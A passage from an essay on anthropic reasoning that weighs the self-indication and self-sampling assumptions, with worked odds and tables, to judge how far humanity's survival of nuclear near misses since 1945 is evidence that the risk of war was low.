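The best-known objection to SIA is a story by Bostrom, set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The existing evidence favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely as the other.

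This follows directly from SIA, and almost everyone finds it absurd, because a philosopher who had done no physics should not be able to settle a question in physics. Bostrom regarded the story as a decisive reason to reject SIA.

Olum largely accepts the conclusion. He argues that if both kinds of universe existed, we would all agree that we were almost certainly in a large one, and he sees no reason to answer differently when only one kind exists. But he adds that a theory may deserve less initial belief in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel SIA's preference for large universes. Without some such principle, SIA would lead us to believe a crank who claimed that every planet has 10 to the power of 10^100 copies on "other planes", because nobody's doubts about the claim are strong enough to outweigh the support SIA gives it.

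He compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You would refuse even if the stranger promised ten million, so your trust must fall as the promise grows. Ćirković replies that he would risk a dollar on the larger promise if the stranger seemed honest, and concludes that SIA supports lunatic theories so long as they include enough observers. The reply has some force, because we doubt the stranger based on experience with people who make large promises, and we have no such experience with universes.

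Ćirković also changes the story so that the theories differ in how densely observers fill space, and argues that the philosopher can then be clearly wrong. If the larger number applied to the part of the universe we can see, an average galaxy would contain about 10^25 observers. But this version is less damaging to SIA than the original. SIA ultimately weights each theory by the number of observers who would see what we see if it were true, and we would expect a galaxy that crowded to look very different from ours.

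The objection that SIA leads to extreme conclusions from thin evidence also applies to SSA. Under SSA, the doomsday argument can make someone almost certain that humanity will end early, whatever experts on war and disease say.

The objection matters less for nuclear war than for cosmology. The philosopher's factor of a trillion comes from extra people who might be us. In the running example, a huge future population produces no such factor because we know we are not in it. The weighting contributes only a factor of 17.4, the ratio of the two survival chances, which the Martian historian would have used without any theory about her own existence. So you can reject the philosopher's reasoning and still accept 28.9:1, but you then need a reason other than SIA, such as the one Thomas gives.

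### Infinite populations

Under SIA, more observers make a theory more likely, so a theory with infinitely many observers is infinitely more likely than any finite alternative. You should therefore be certain that the universe is infinite, even before making any astronomical observations. Ćirković objects to this conclusion and to its consequence for comparing safe and dangerous worlds. If both worlds are infinite and life has some fixed chance of arising in each region, infinitely many people in each world have our record, so it isn't clear that one world has more of them.

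His own rewriting of the philosopher's story suggests comparing densities instead of totals. Out of every million planets like ours, 109,000 would have our record in the safe world and 3,800 in the dangerous one, however many planets there are, so the odds are 28.9:1 again. This remedy is imperfect, because the density of an infinite collection depends on the order in which you count it. You could list the planets in an order that made the share of survivors look the same in both worlds. Counting outwards from any point in space seems the natural method, but SIA doesn't require it.

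The difficulty also applies to SSA, since, according to Ćirković, every anthropic assumption becomes empty when the reference class is infinite. It affects ordinary reasoning about chance too, because in an infinite universe infinitely many fair coins have landed heads a thousand times in a row. We still trust probabilities for coin tosses, so it would be odd to distrust the same arithmetic only when it concerns wars. But the certainty that the universe is infinite does come from SIA, and it remains a reason to doubt that SIA is exactly right.

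### Hazards that every habitable planet shares

Turchin accepts that SIA is a strong argument against extreme forms of the anthropic shadow. Suppose that catastrophes sterilise half of the remaining living Earth-like planets every 100 million years in one universe, and every 200 million years in another. After 4.5 billion years, the second universe has about six million times as many living planets. (Turchin gives 500 million, which seems to be a slip.) An observer is therefore far more likely to be in the safer universe. But he argues that SIA can't remove the shadow completely, and gives three reasons.

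Some hazards may be necessary for life like ours. A giant impact probably created the Moon, comets may have brought water to Earth, and the impact that killed the dinosaurs probably let mammals take over. If every habitable planet needs asteroids, there is no safer kind of planet that SIA could make more probable, and everyone alive has been lucky.

If you already know that every habitable planet faces the same danger, the self-indication assumption has no mistake to correct. You have only one hypothesis, so no evidence can change your mind. The same would be true of an ordinary Bayesian who had never heard of anthropics. You would have learned about the danger from astronomy or geology, and would not need to multiply the number of craters by a correction factor.

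Turchin also points out that dangerous planets may be more common than safe ones. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and ten others are certain to survive, about a hundred dangerous planets and ten safe ones will survive, so you would probably be on a dangerous one. This is correct, but survival still shifted the odds towards safety by the full factor of 100, from 1,000:1 for a dangerous planet to 10:1. A strong initial belief in danger can persist despite a good record, as it did for the person in the running example who began by thinking the dangerous world a hundred times as likely as the safe one.

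His other reason is that whatever makes a planet dangerous may also make observers more common. For instance, life might spread more easily between planets whose stars are close together, but those planets would also be hit more often. Observers can then be concentrated in dangerous places, and SIA would raise your estimate of the risk.

These considerations barely affect the nuclear case. Life needs water, and may need asteroids, but the conditions for life don't determine the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch. Both worlds in the running example are possible futures for the same species on the same planet in 1945, so neither was more likely to have produced observers by then. Someone could argue that only quarrelsome species build nuclear weapons quickly. If quarrelsome species were ten times as likely to reach the nuclear age, and also had the higher w, the odds in favor of the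 safe world would fall from 28.9:1 to 2.9:1.

But that evidence would come from our having nuclear weapons, and an outsider watching the Earth would use it in the same way. We also know far more about how quarrelsome humans are from our own history than from speculation about other species. Turchin thinks survivorship may hide some of the risk of an accidental nuclear war. A war would be unlikely to kill everyone, which limits the effect, but it would probably leave fewer scientists to discuss such questions, so most of the discussion would be in worlds without a war. Under SIA this does not change the odds, because each world's weight still depends on how many people in it have our record.

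## The answer under the self-sampling assumption

Under SIA the odds for the safe world are 28.9:1, however many planets exist and however many people will live in the future. SSA gives the same odds if Earth is the only inhabited planet and its future population would be the same in the safe world as in the dangerous one. If either condition fails, the odds can be much lower. The reference class is always everyone who ever lives, before or after the dangerous period, because a narrower class would change the odds for separate reasons.

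### One planet

Jessica Taylor calculated in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* that SSA rejects the anthropic shadow on a single planet. Taylor had expected SSA to support it, which is a natural expectation because under SSA your existence alone doesn't favour either world.

Taylor's example has one inhabited planet, where a cold war may or may not take place. The latent nuclear risk is either high, with a 99% chance that a cold war would end in extinction, or low, with a 10% chance. The four combinations are equally likely. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity has died out. Taylor leaves out the people who live during the cold war.

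| Possible history | People (billions) | Probability under SSA | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 1 | 24.75% | 14% |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 2 | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| High risk, no cold war | 2 | 25% | 29% |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 1 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 2 | 22.5% | 26% |
| Low risk, no cold war | 2 | 25% | 29% |

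Before you know when you live, the probability of high risk is 50% under SSA and 43.6% under SIA. The SIA figure is lower because a history that ends early has half as many people and so counts for half as much.

Then you learn that there was a cold war and that you live after it. Only two of the six histories remain, those in which humanity survived a cold war. Both have two billion people, half of them born afterwards, so your position in time is equally likely in both. The ratio of the low-risk history's probability to the high-risk one's is 22.5% to 0.25% under SSA and 26% to 0.29% under SIA. Both assumptions give odds of 90:1 for low risk, and the probability of high risk falls to 1.1%.

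Under SSA, survival is evidence that the risk was low, because the reference class includes people who lived before the cold war. If the cold war had killed everyone, a billion people would still have lived before it, and you would have been one of them. With a single planet, the probability of finding yourself after the cold war is 0.5% if the risk was high and 45% if it was low. You can keep the anthropic shadow in this case only by assuming that you could not have been born before the cold war.

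SSA and SIA start from different probabilities in this example because of the doomsday argument. Trammell gave a simpler case in the comments on Thomas's paper. A planet has one person in each of two periods, and the chance of extinction between them is equally likely to be 50% or zero. In the first period, someone who uses SIA gives the 50% risk a probability of 1/2. Someone who uses SSA gives it 3/5, because you are more likely to be the first person if there may never be a second. By the second period, both give it 1/3. Survival is evidence against the danger under both assumptions, and under SSA it also removes the initial reason for extra pessimism.

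The running example works the same way. Suppose one unit of people lives before the dangerous period and, if there is no war, r units live after it. In any history that contains people with our record, the total is 1 + r, whether the world is safe or dangerous. The chance of being one of the people after the danger is therefore r/(1 + r) in both worlds, so it cancels, leaving the ratio of the joint likelihoods, 28.9:1, for any value of r.

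Taylor concludes from this that, in general, SSA and SIA disagree only if the worlds that your evidence leaves open have different populations. They agree if there is only one planet and its future is the same in either world.

### Many planets that share one unknown risk

Other planets can make the populations differ. Suppose there are a thousand planets like ours, and near misses become wars either 2% of the time on all of them or 30% of the time on all of them. Outcomes on different planets are independent. Let r be 10, so a planet that survives has ten times as many people after the danger as before it.

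In the safe world, about 818 planets survive. They have 8,185 units of people after the danger, compared with 1,000 units before it across all planets, so 89% of all observers live after the danger. In the dangerous world, 47 planets survive and have 470 units of people after the danger, so 32% of observers live after it. A planet is 17.4 times as likely to survive in the safe world, but a random observer is only 2.8 times as likely to live after the danger. Multiplying 2.8 by the factor of 1.66 from the ten near misses gives odds of 4.6:1 in favor of the safe world.

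The general formula follows from the same count. Let L be the joint likelihood, the chance that a planet survives with exactly our record. For each planet, we should expect L × r units of people who live after the danger and remember that record, out of 1 + rs units in all. Under SSA, the probability of our evidence is the share of observers who have it, so

likelihood = L × r/(1 + rs).

On a single planet the denominator was 1 + r in both worlds. Here it is 1 + rs, where s is the survival chance. Because s is smaller in the dangerous world, the total there is smaller and each survivor makes up a larger share of it, which offsets part of the evidence in L. As r grows, r/(1 + rs) approaches 1/s, so the likelihood approaches L/s, the conditional likelihood that takes survival for granted, and the anthropic shadow becomes complete.

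| r | Share of observers after the danger, safe world | Same share, dangerous world | Odds for the safe world | Yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 0.47% | 26.9:1 | 0.38% |
| 1 | 45% | 4.5% | 16.7:1 | 0.45% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% | 4.6:1 | 0.87% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% | 2.0:1 | 1.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 1.7:1 | 1.6% |

If r is large, almost everyone in both worlds lives after the danger, so finding yourself there tells you almost nothing about which world you are in. If r is small, living after the danger is unusual in both worlds but much more so in the dangerous one, so finding yourself there tells you nearly as much as it would if there were only one planet.

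The true value of r depends on how long humanity lasts. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, puts your place in the order of human births at about 60 billion and considers possible totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion births. If planets that survive reach 100 billion people, r is about 0.7 and the odds are 19:1. If they reach 100 trillion, r is nearly 1,700 and the odds are 1.7:1. So the anthropic shadow is strongest for people who expect humanity to have an enormous future if it survives.

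The comments on Taylor's post work through a similar case with 100 planets that all have the same level of risk. After a cold war on every planet, one planet survives if the risk is high and 90 survive if it is low. Taylor first put the chance of living after the cold war at 0.5% if the risk is high and 45% if it is low, which would have given 90:1 again. A commenter pointed out that the total should include people on the destroyed planets. In the corrected figures, 1 in 101 people lives after the cold war if the risk is high, and 90 in 190 do if it is low. The odds are therefore about 48:1 for low risk under SSA, compared with 90:1 under SIA.

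Taylor and the commenter still disagreed about whether to call this an anthropic shadow. The commenter thought so, because SSA leaves survivors more worried than SIA does. Taylor thought not, because people who believe in the shadow say that survivors can't update towards low risk at all, and 48:1 is a large update.

Taylor has the better case with those numbers, but they assume that as many people live after the cold war as before it. With ten times as many afterwards, the odds would be 9.9:1, and with a hundred times as many they would be 2:1. Finnveden made the same assumption in the comments on Thomas's paper, in an example with two planets and a risk of either 50% or 10%. For someone in the second period, the probability of the higher risk was 38.5% under SSA and 35.7% under SIA. Finnveden's claim that the gap can never be very large with a broad reference class holds when the two periods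 have equal populations, because the SSA probability then can't rise above 41%. With a large enough second period, though, it approaches the prior of 50%.

A few planets are enough to produce most of the effect. When r is 10, the odds for the safe world are 28.9:1 if Earth is alone, 18.6:1 if there is one other planet with the same unknown risk, 7.2:1 if there are ten planets in all, and 4.8:1 if there are a hundred.

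### People who have not been born yet

The calculation so far gives the safe and dangerous worlds the same future once they survive. Their futures probably differ, because the near misses will continue. At a 3.75% risk of war a year, the dangerous world would go about 27 years on average before a war, while the safe world would go about 400.

We now return to a single planet and assume that a dangerous world that survives will hold 10 units of people in all, and a safe world that survives will hold 100. Both worlds have the same number of people alive now, so a random observer is ten times as likely to be one of them in the dangerous world. This lowers the odds for the safe world from 28.9:1 to 2.9:1 and triples the average yearly risk, from 0.37% to 1.1%.

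This is the doomsday argument. It differs from the anthropic shadow, which comes from wars that may have happened in the past and can at most cancel the evidence from survival, leaving odds of 1.7:1 in the running example. The doomsday shift comes from people who may live in the future and has no such limit. If the safe world will hold 1,000 units and the dangerous one 10, the odds are 1:3.5, so SSA favours the dangerous world after ten near misses without a war. The doomsday shift would also apply to someone who knew that the past had been perfectly safe, if one possible future were much longer than another.

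The shift is small unless survival leads to a much larger population. Suppose that about 130 million people are born each year until a war ends humanity, and that the yearly risk in each world stays the same. The safe world would then add about 52 billion people on average to Mogensen's 60 billion, and the dangerous one about 3.5 billion. The odds would fall only from 28.9:1 to about 19:1. The shift would be tenfold only if a humanity that avoided nuclear war grew far beyond its present size, perhaps by settling other planets.

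Mogensen has a version of the argument that doesn't use birth order. Many writers think we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet spread beyond Earth. If so, people alive now are among the most important who will ever live, because they can change the chance that humanity survives. Suppose 10 billion people live through this period. They are a tenth of all humans if the total is 100 billion, and one in 10,000 if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, being one of them favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, just as your birth number does in the usual argument. Mogensen thinks the usual argument fails but this one doesn't, although you can avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that people today can affect the distant future.

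His argument bears on nuclear war because the danger is not over. Someone who thinks that the next few decades will decide whether humanity has a vast future is already committed to most of his premises. Under SSA, that person has to be less confident in the vast future, in the importance of the present, or in the safe world.

### What happens to the doomsday shift if there are many planets

The doomsday shift also changes if there are civilisations on other planets. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, by Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, argues that if there are many civilisations, we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all the people in all of them. Our early birth number is then no evidence about our own civilisation in particular, but it does suggest that almost all civilisations are short-lived, unless we were previously very confident that most of them last.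 The paper calls this a universal doomsday. Neither the original argument nor the universal one works under SIA.

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains why the ordinary argument fails if there are many civilisations. Suppose a long-lived civilisation has R times as many people as a short-lived one. Before you know your birth number, you are R times as likely to be in any given long-lived civilisation as in any given short-lived one. Learning that you were born early cancels that factor exactly. The chance that your own civilisation will last is then the share of civilisations that do.

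The share of civilisations that are long-lived remains uncertain, and an early birth number favours theories on which it is small. The effect is often mild. If you give equal weight to every share from 0 to 100%, and long-lived civilisations have a thousand times as many people as short-lived ones, your early birth number lowers the chance that our civilisation will last from 50% to about 14%. If there is only one civilisation, the ordinary doomsday argument lowers that chance from 50% to 0.1%.

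*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) accepts the conclusion but corrects the reasoning. The calculation should compare whole theories, such as one in which every civilisation is short-lived and one in which every civilisation lasts. The many-planet version of the running example also does this, comparing a universe where w is 2% everywhere with one where it is 30% everywhere.

The result is different if one universe contains both safe and unsafe planets. The table gives the odds under SSA with everyone in the reference class. These are the odds for the safe world, except in the last row, which gives the odds for being on a safe planet.

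| What exists | r = 10 in both worlds | 100 units of people on a surviving safe planet, 10 on a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 28.9:1 | 2.9:1 |
| Many planets, all safe or all dangerous | 4.6:1 | 1:2.0 |
| Many planets, half safe and half dangerous | 28.9:1 | 28.9:1 |

In the last row, both kinds of planet exist, so the total number of observers is fixed and isn't evidence for either answer. The only question is which kind of planet you are on, and for every person with our record on a dangerous planet there are 28.9 on a safe one.

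In *How to Select Observers*, Garisto (2020) explains the difference with a prison that has one block of two cells and another of six, all of them full. You are in cell number 2. Each block has a cell with that number, so the chance that you are in the small block is one half. If you instead choose at random between an urn of two balls and an urn of six, and draw ball number 2, the chance that you chose the small urn is three quarters, by the same reasoning as in Bostrom's urn example. The answers differ because all the prisoners exist together, whereas nobody drew a ball from the other urn.

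Garisto argues that doomsday effects arise only if someone or something first selects a world and then selects an observer from it. He finds the assumptions this requires about humanity's future somewhat unreasonable. The running example seems to require them, since w was either 2% or 30% and only one value is real, but the deciding factor is whether that value is the same everywhere.

### What this costs SSA

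Suppose astronomers discovered thousands of civilisations at about our stage of history, and that whatever makes near misses dangerous is common to all of them. If r is 10, someone who relies on SSA would have to raise their estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war on Earth from 0.37% to 0.87% because of the number of civilisations alone. The astronomers would not have learned whether any of those civilisations had fought a nuclear war, or anything new about Soviet radar or American submarines.

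A defender of SSA can reply that the number of planets also matters when we ask whether life on Earth is evidence that life arises easily, and that SSA treats survival the same way. If there are thousands of planets, some will get through their cold wars however dangerous these are, and observers on those planets should not be surprised that theirs did. This reply is consistent, and it is the best case for an anthropic shadow that uses a broad reference class.

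The reply works only if the other planets share our unknown value of w. Some of what determines w may be common to all technological species, such as how well intelligent creatures make decisions under extreme pressure. But much of what we don't know about w is local, such as the faults in particular computers. If each planet's w depends on its own institutions, other planets' fates are unconnected with ours, and r = 10 in both worlds, which gives 28.9:1 however many planets there are. A very large universe would contain planets of both kinds, which also gives 28.9:1. So even someone who accepts SSA should think that the anthropic shadow weakens the evidence from the nuclear record less than the 4.6:1 in the example suggests, though nobody knows how much less.

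SSA has another drawback, which does not depend on other planets. Imagine someone in 1945 who knows that the chance of getting through the next 80 years without a nuclear war is 82%, and that survival would bring ten times as many people as had lived before. Under SSA, if there is only one planet, this person should be only 29% confident that humanity will survive, because someone born before the danger is a much more typical observer if nobody is born after it. Their confidence should therefore differ from the known chance, even though they have no other information about the war.

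Thomas traces this to a choice about when beliefs should match known chances. If the outcome of a coin toss affects how many people exist, you can't always give heads a probability of one half both before and after you learn who you are. SSA keeps the match for someone who doesn't yet know who or when they are, and so breaks it for everybody else. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill relies on the match for people in ordinary situations, and he thinks it matters much less what someone with total amnesia should believe. His choice seems right for estimating the risk of nuclear war, because everyone who makes such an estimate knows what year it is.

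Finnveden pointed out that the anthropic shadow also weakens if the reference class contains many people whose numbers don't depend on whether planets like ours survive, such as the inhabitants of worlds that never develop nuclear weapons. If there are 100 units of them for every planet like ours, the odds for r = 10 rise from 4.6:1 to 26.9:1. SSA's answer therefore depends on how many such people there are and whether they belong in the reference class.

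## Who counts as an observer, and wars that leave survivors

So far the reference class has included everyone who ever lives. SSA also allows narrower classes, which give different answers. If there are many planets like ours and the class contains only people who live after the danger, the odds for the safe world fall to 1.7:1. The answer also depends on whether a nuclear war leaves survivors, because they can find the war in their own history.

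### Narrower classes

The physics paper *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?* asks whether the ancient Egyptians count as observers, and what happens if past observers die out or forget their measurements. It argues that many reference classes are plausible and that its answer about the energy of empty space depends enormously on the choice.

Under SSA, survival counts as evidence only because the reference class includes people who lived before the danger, such as the ancient Egyptians, even though none of them could have died in a nuclear war. If you remove everyone who lived before the danger was over, the only people you could have been are survivors.

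The table gives the odds for several classes, assuming that there are many planets like ours with the same unknown w and that a war leaves no survivors.

| Reference class | Odds for the safe world | Yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who ever lives, if surviving planets reach 100 billion births | 19:1 | 0.42% |
| Everyone who ever lives, if surviving planets reach 100 trillion births | 1.7:1 | 1.6% |
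| People alive at any time from 1945 to now | 10:1 | 0.57% |
| People who reason about anthropics, from 1995 to now | 3.0:1 | 1.1% |
| People alive now | 1.7:1 | 1.6% |
| Only people with exactly our evidence | 1:1 | 2.0% |

The figures for the classes that begin in 1945 and 1995 count years lived and assume a steady population. Of the 81 years since 1945, people on an average planet are alive for 73 in the safe world and 25 in the dangerous one. Survivors are rarer in the dangerous world, but they share the class with fewer other people, which reduces the odds from 28.9:1 to 10:1. The real population has more than tripled since 1945, and accounting for this gives recent years more weight and lowers the odds to about 8:1.

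Turchin thinks most people who reason about anthropics started in the 1990s or later. Much of the danger in the example was over by 1995, so this class consists largely of people whose planets had already survived most of it.

If the reference class contains only people alive now, all its members live on planets that have survived, so survival is not evidence about the risk of war. The remaining 1.7:1 ratio comes from the number of near misses. If the class contains only people with exactly our evidence, that ratio also disappears when there are enough planets, because everyone in the class has seen ten near misses and no war. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* claims that the choice of class does not matter if the class is large enough, but its framework is neither SSA nor SIA.

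### When the class has no members

The reference class almost certainly has members if there are many planets. With only one planet, a class of people alive now is empty in every history in which a war has killed everyone, so SSA needs a further rule for those histories.

One rule is to discard the histories with no observers before comparing the safe world with the dangerous one. Another is to keep the two worlds at their starting odds and discard those histories within each world. The table shows the effect of each rule on the running example before the near misses are taken into account.

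| Possible history | Starting probability | Discard empty histories first | Condition within each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe world, no war | 40.93% | 94.6% | 50% |
| Safe world, war | 9.07% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous world, no war | 2.35% | 5.4% | 50% |
| Dangerous world, war | 47.65% | 0 | 0 |

If you discard the empty histories first, the odds for the safe world rise to 17.4:1, and the ten near misses raise them to 28.9:1. If you condition within each world, the odds start at 1:1, and the near misses raise them to 1.7:1. So on one planet, the whole anthropic shadow depends on which rule you choose.

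Bostrom's own theory favours discarding first. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he gives a formula that he calls the Observation Equation. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × the sum of P(v)/n(v).

The sum runs over every possible observer-moment that has evidence e and for which h is true. For each observer-moment, v is the possible world that contains it, P(v) is the prior probability of that world, and n(v) is the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to the reference class. The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

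Suppose the reference class is everyone alive now. A peaceful history with our record contains eight billion people, all with our evidence. Each contributes the history's probability divided by eight billion, so together they contribute its full probability. A history in which everyone died contributes nothing. The ratio of the two worlds' sums is therefore the ratio of their joint likelihoods, 28.9:1. On a single planet, the formula gives this result for every class in the first table, as long as the future is the same in both worlds.

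Conditioning within each world resembles the step that Thomas criticises in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' study of human extinction. The rule treats it as given that someone is alive now, although that fact is evidence about w.

Another problem with that rule is that the result depends on what you call a hypothesis and what you call an event. Suppose that in 1945 a coin toss decided whether the world would be safe or dangerous, perhaps by settling which of two engineers would design the warning systems. If you treat the toss and everything after it as one hypothesis and discard empty histories within it, you get 28.9:1. If you treat the two results of the toss as two hypotheses, you get 1.7:1. The probabilities of all the histories are the same in both descriptions, so it is hard to see why the odds should differ. Discarding empty histories first gives 28.9:1 either way.

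The anthropic shadow returns as the number of planets grows, because more planets make it likely that someone is in the reference class even if the world is dangerous. With a class of people alive now, the Observation Equation gives 28.9:1 for one planet, 17.5:1 for two that share the same unknown w, 4.3:1 for ten and 1.7:1 for a hundred. Bostrom makes a similar point about the origin of life in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book. With a wider class, fewer planets are enough to make it nearly certain that someone in it exists.

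### Why Bostrom counts moments and not people

Bostrom first stated SSA for whole observers, but came to think that this left out information. He imagines a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2 without knowing which room he is in. It seems right for him to be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1. SSA for whole observers can't give this answer, because there is only one observer he could be. A version that samples from observer-moments gives it, because two-thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1.

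Counting moments also accounts for some people living longer than others. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković adds the case of a humanity that becomes immortal and stops growing. The doomsday argument might then be right that few more people will ever be born, even though nothing bad has happened. He thinks it would be unfair to count people the same way before and after such a change.

Bostrom uses observer-moments mainly to let the reference class change from one moment to another. He returns to the machine that creates a black-bearded man, and also a white-bearded one if a coin lands heads. This time everyone spends an hour in the dark and an hour with the lights on. With the lights on, you see that your beard is black. If all moments are in one class, the fraction in which someone knows his beard is black is a half if the coin landed tails and a quarter if it landed heads, so the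 odds are 2:1 for tails. If the moments in which someone knows his beard is black form their own class, everyone in it has seen the same thing, and the odds stay at 1:1.

Splitting the reference class this way removes the shift behind the doomsday argument without SIA. Bostrom wanted to remove it because of cases like Adam and Eve, the first two people, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. If the class includes all of humanity, they should be almost certain that Eve will not become pregnant, because otherwise they would be absurdly early among all humans. Bostrom shows only that splitting the class is permissible, so people who accept this conclusion about Adam and Eve may keep everyone in one class.

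He does rule out the narrowest class, which contains only moments that you can't tell apart from your own. In a large enough universe, someone will make almost any observation by accident or delusion. Suppose one theory implies that nearly everyone measures the same temperature as we do for the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and another implies that only a few deluded people do. Both guarantee that someone has our evidence, so with the narrowest class our measurements could not favour either theory, and cosmology would be impossible. The last row of the first table gives 1:1 for the same reason, so there is good reason to set it aside.

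Bostrom expects reasonable people to differ over classes between the extremes, as they do over prior probabilities. He suggests trusting a result more if it holds for any class that a reasonable person might choose. By that test, the record is fairly solid evidence for the safe world, because it favours that world under every class in the table except the narrowest. The strength of the evidence depends much more on the choice of class. A complete anthropic shadow requires many planets with the same unknown w and a class made up almost entirely of survivors.

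### Classes that depend on the date

Anything you build into such a class can no longer serve as evidence, even though the class may look natural because everyone who asks the question today is alive today. Bostrom's example is a class limited to observers who are thinking that their planet is about 4.5 billion years old. Brandon Carter had argued that the time evolution took to produce us is a clue to how many improbable steps it required. Someone who used this class could learn nothing from that time, because its members would all find the same figure however fast or slow evolution usually was. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to choose such a class.

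The class of people alive eighty years after 1945 is similar. Its definition does not mention war, but if war kills everyone, the class can only include people in worlds where no such war had happened by then.

The online post *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* takes this to an extreme by counting as observers only those who know that King George VI had exactly five siblings. No observer could then find that he had four, so one could "explain" the number of his siblings by pointing out that we exist. One could "explain" anything else we know in the same way.

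The obvious answer is that a person who has never heard of George VI still exists, while a person who died in a nuclear war does not. The paper casts doubt on this answer, and the doubt seems justified under SSA. Every reference class leaves out people who were never born, but the narrow class also leaves out people who did live, such as everyone who worried about the bomb in 1950 and died in 1990. A defender of the date-based class has to explain why you could not have been one of them.

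A further objection is that someone who uses such a class will change their mind for no good reason. For example, a woman is twenty in 1945 and lives on one of many planets with the same unknown w. Her reference class is everyone alive at the time. She gives the safe and the dangerous world equal odds, and calculates that if her planet has ten near misses and no war in the next eighty years, the odds for the safe world should be 28.9:1. Eighty years later this has happened, but her class is now everyone alive today, so she concludes that the odds are 1.7:1.

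She could also lose money. In 1945 she would pay up to 96.7 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the world is safe, with a refund unless there are exactly ten near misses and no war. Eighty years later she would sell the same ticket for 62.4 cents. She would lose about 34 cents whenever the ticket isn't refunded, and she could have known this from the start. Someone who always puts everyone in the class would not have this problem. If ten times as many people live after the danger as before it, that person's odds for this record are 4.6:1 both in 1945 and today.

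The standard reply comes from Bostrom's treatment of the beards. Under Bayes's rule, you keep your earlier conditional beliefs if you have only gained information. But a person also loses information as time passes. In 1945 the woman knew "It is 1945", and she can't know that now. Her evidence today therefore doesn't include all her old evidence, so Bayes's rule does not require her to carry out the plan she made at twenty.

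This reply shows that the woman has not contradicted herself, but it gives her no reason to change her mind. She always knew that the date would change, and she learns nothing from the change about Soviet radar or the temperament of submarine captains. If two people with different reference classes can both be reasonable, as Bostrom thinks, the one whose class doesn't require abandoning a sensible plan seems to have made the better choice.

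Reference classes that depend on the moment are attractive because they stop the doomsday argument by leaving out future people. But if they also leave out past people, and there are many planets like ours, they produce a complete anthropic shadow. A class of everyone alive from 1945 to now would avoid the doomsday argument and still give 10:1, though nothing in Bostrom's theory singles out that class.

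### How many people a war would leave

So far, the running example has assumed that a war kills everyone. Jeff Kaufman questioned this assumption in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post about mutually assured destruction, the idea that fear of retaliation kept the superpowers from attacking each other. He imagines a demon that tosses a coin and kills everyone after 40% of tails. If the coin is fair, survivors see heads 62.5% of the time, which is more than the true rate of 50% but less than the 100% they would see if every tails were deadly.

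Kaufman thinks a nuclear war would have killed billions but left many survivors. We therefore see peace too often, by roughly the ratio of today's population to the population a war would have left. The closer those two populations are, the stronger the evidence that deterrence worked.

The best-known recent estimates come from climate and crop models published in *Nature Food* in August 2022. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia might kill 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion might then starve because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. About 99% of the people in the United States, Russia, Europe and China would die. A smaller war between India and Pakistan might starve more than 2 billion. In a world of eight billion, about a third of the population would survive the larger war and up to three-quarters would survive the smaller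 one.

Nuclear war looks much less likely to cause human extinction than to kill a billion people. The median expert at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a 10% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a billion people within the century, and a 1% chance that they would cause human extinction. Climate models from the past decade suggest that parts of the world would remain habitable after a nuclear war, although the effects on climate could be larger or smaller than the models predict.

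In the running example, m is the number of people alive today on a planet that has had a war, divided by the number on a planet that has not. Its value depends on when the war happened and what followed. A war in 1950 would have involved far fewer weapons than one in 1985, and its survivors would have had longer to rebuild. A war that spoiled farmland and broke up states might have kept the population low for generations.

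Suppose again that there are many planets with the same unknown w, and that the reference class is everyone alive now. The share of those people who live on a planet without a war is

s/(s + (1 − s)m).

Multiplying the ratio of these shares by 1.66, for the ten near misses, gives the odds for the safe world.

| m | People alive now with no war in their past, safe world | Same share, dangerous world | Odds for the safe world | Yearly risk of war |
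|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 4.7% | 28.9:1 | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 9.0% | 16.7:1 | 0.45% |
| 1/3 | 93% | 13% | 12:1 | 0.52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 33% | 4.9:1 | 0.84% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.7:1 | 1.6% |

If a war leaves a third of the population, the odds are 12:1, so most of the evidence from survival remains even with the reference class most favourable to the anthropic shadow. Only the average share of the population that survives, m, matters in this calculation, even if some wars would kill everyone and others hardly anyone. If one war in ten caused extinction and the others left a third of the population, m would be 0.3 and the odds 11:1.

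Under SIA the odds stay at 28.9:1 for every value of m, because people with a war in their past don't share our record.

Survivors also make the problem of the empty class almost irrelevant. If every war on a single planet left at least one person, a class of people alive now would never be empty, and SSA would give 28.9:1 under either rule. Oddly, the rule of conditioning within each world therefore gives 1.7:1 if wars leave nobody but 28.9:1 if each leaves one survivor. If one war in ten causes extinction, it gives 26.7:1. A defender of the shadow who relies on this rule has to believe that nearly every nuclear war would kill everyone, and the evidence is against that.

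### The wars we should expect to find

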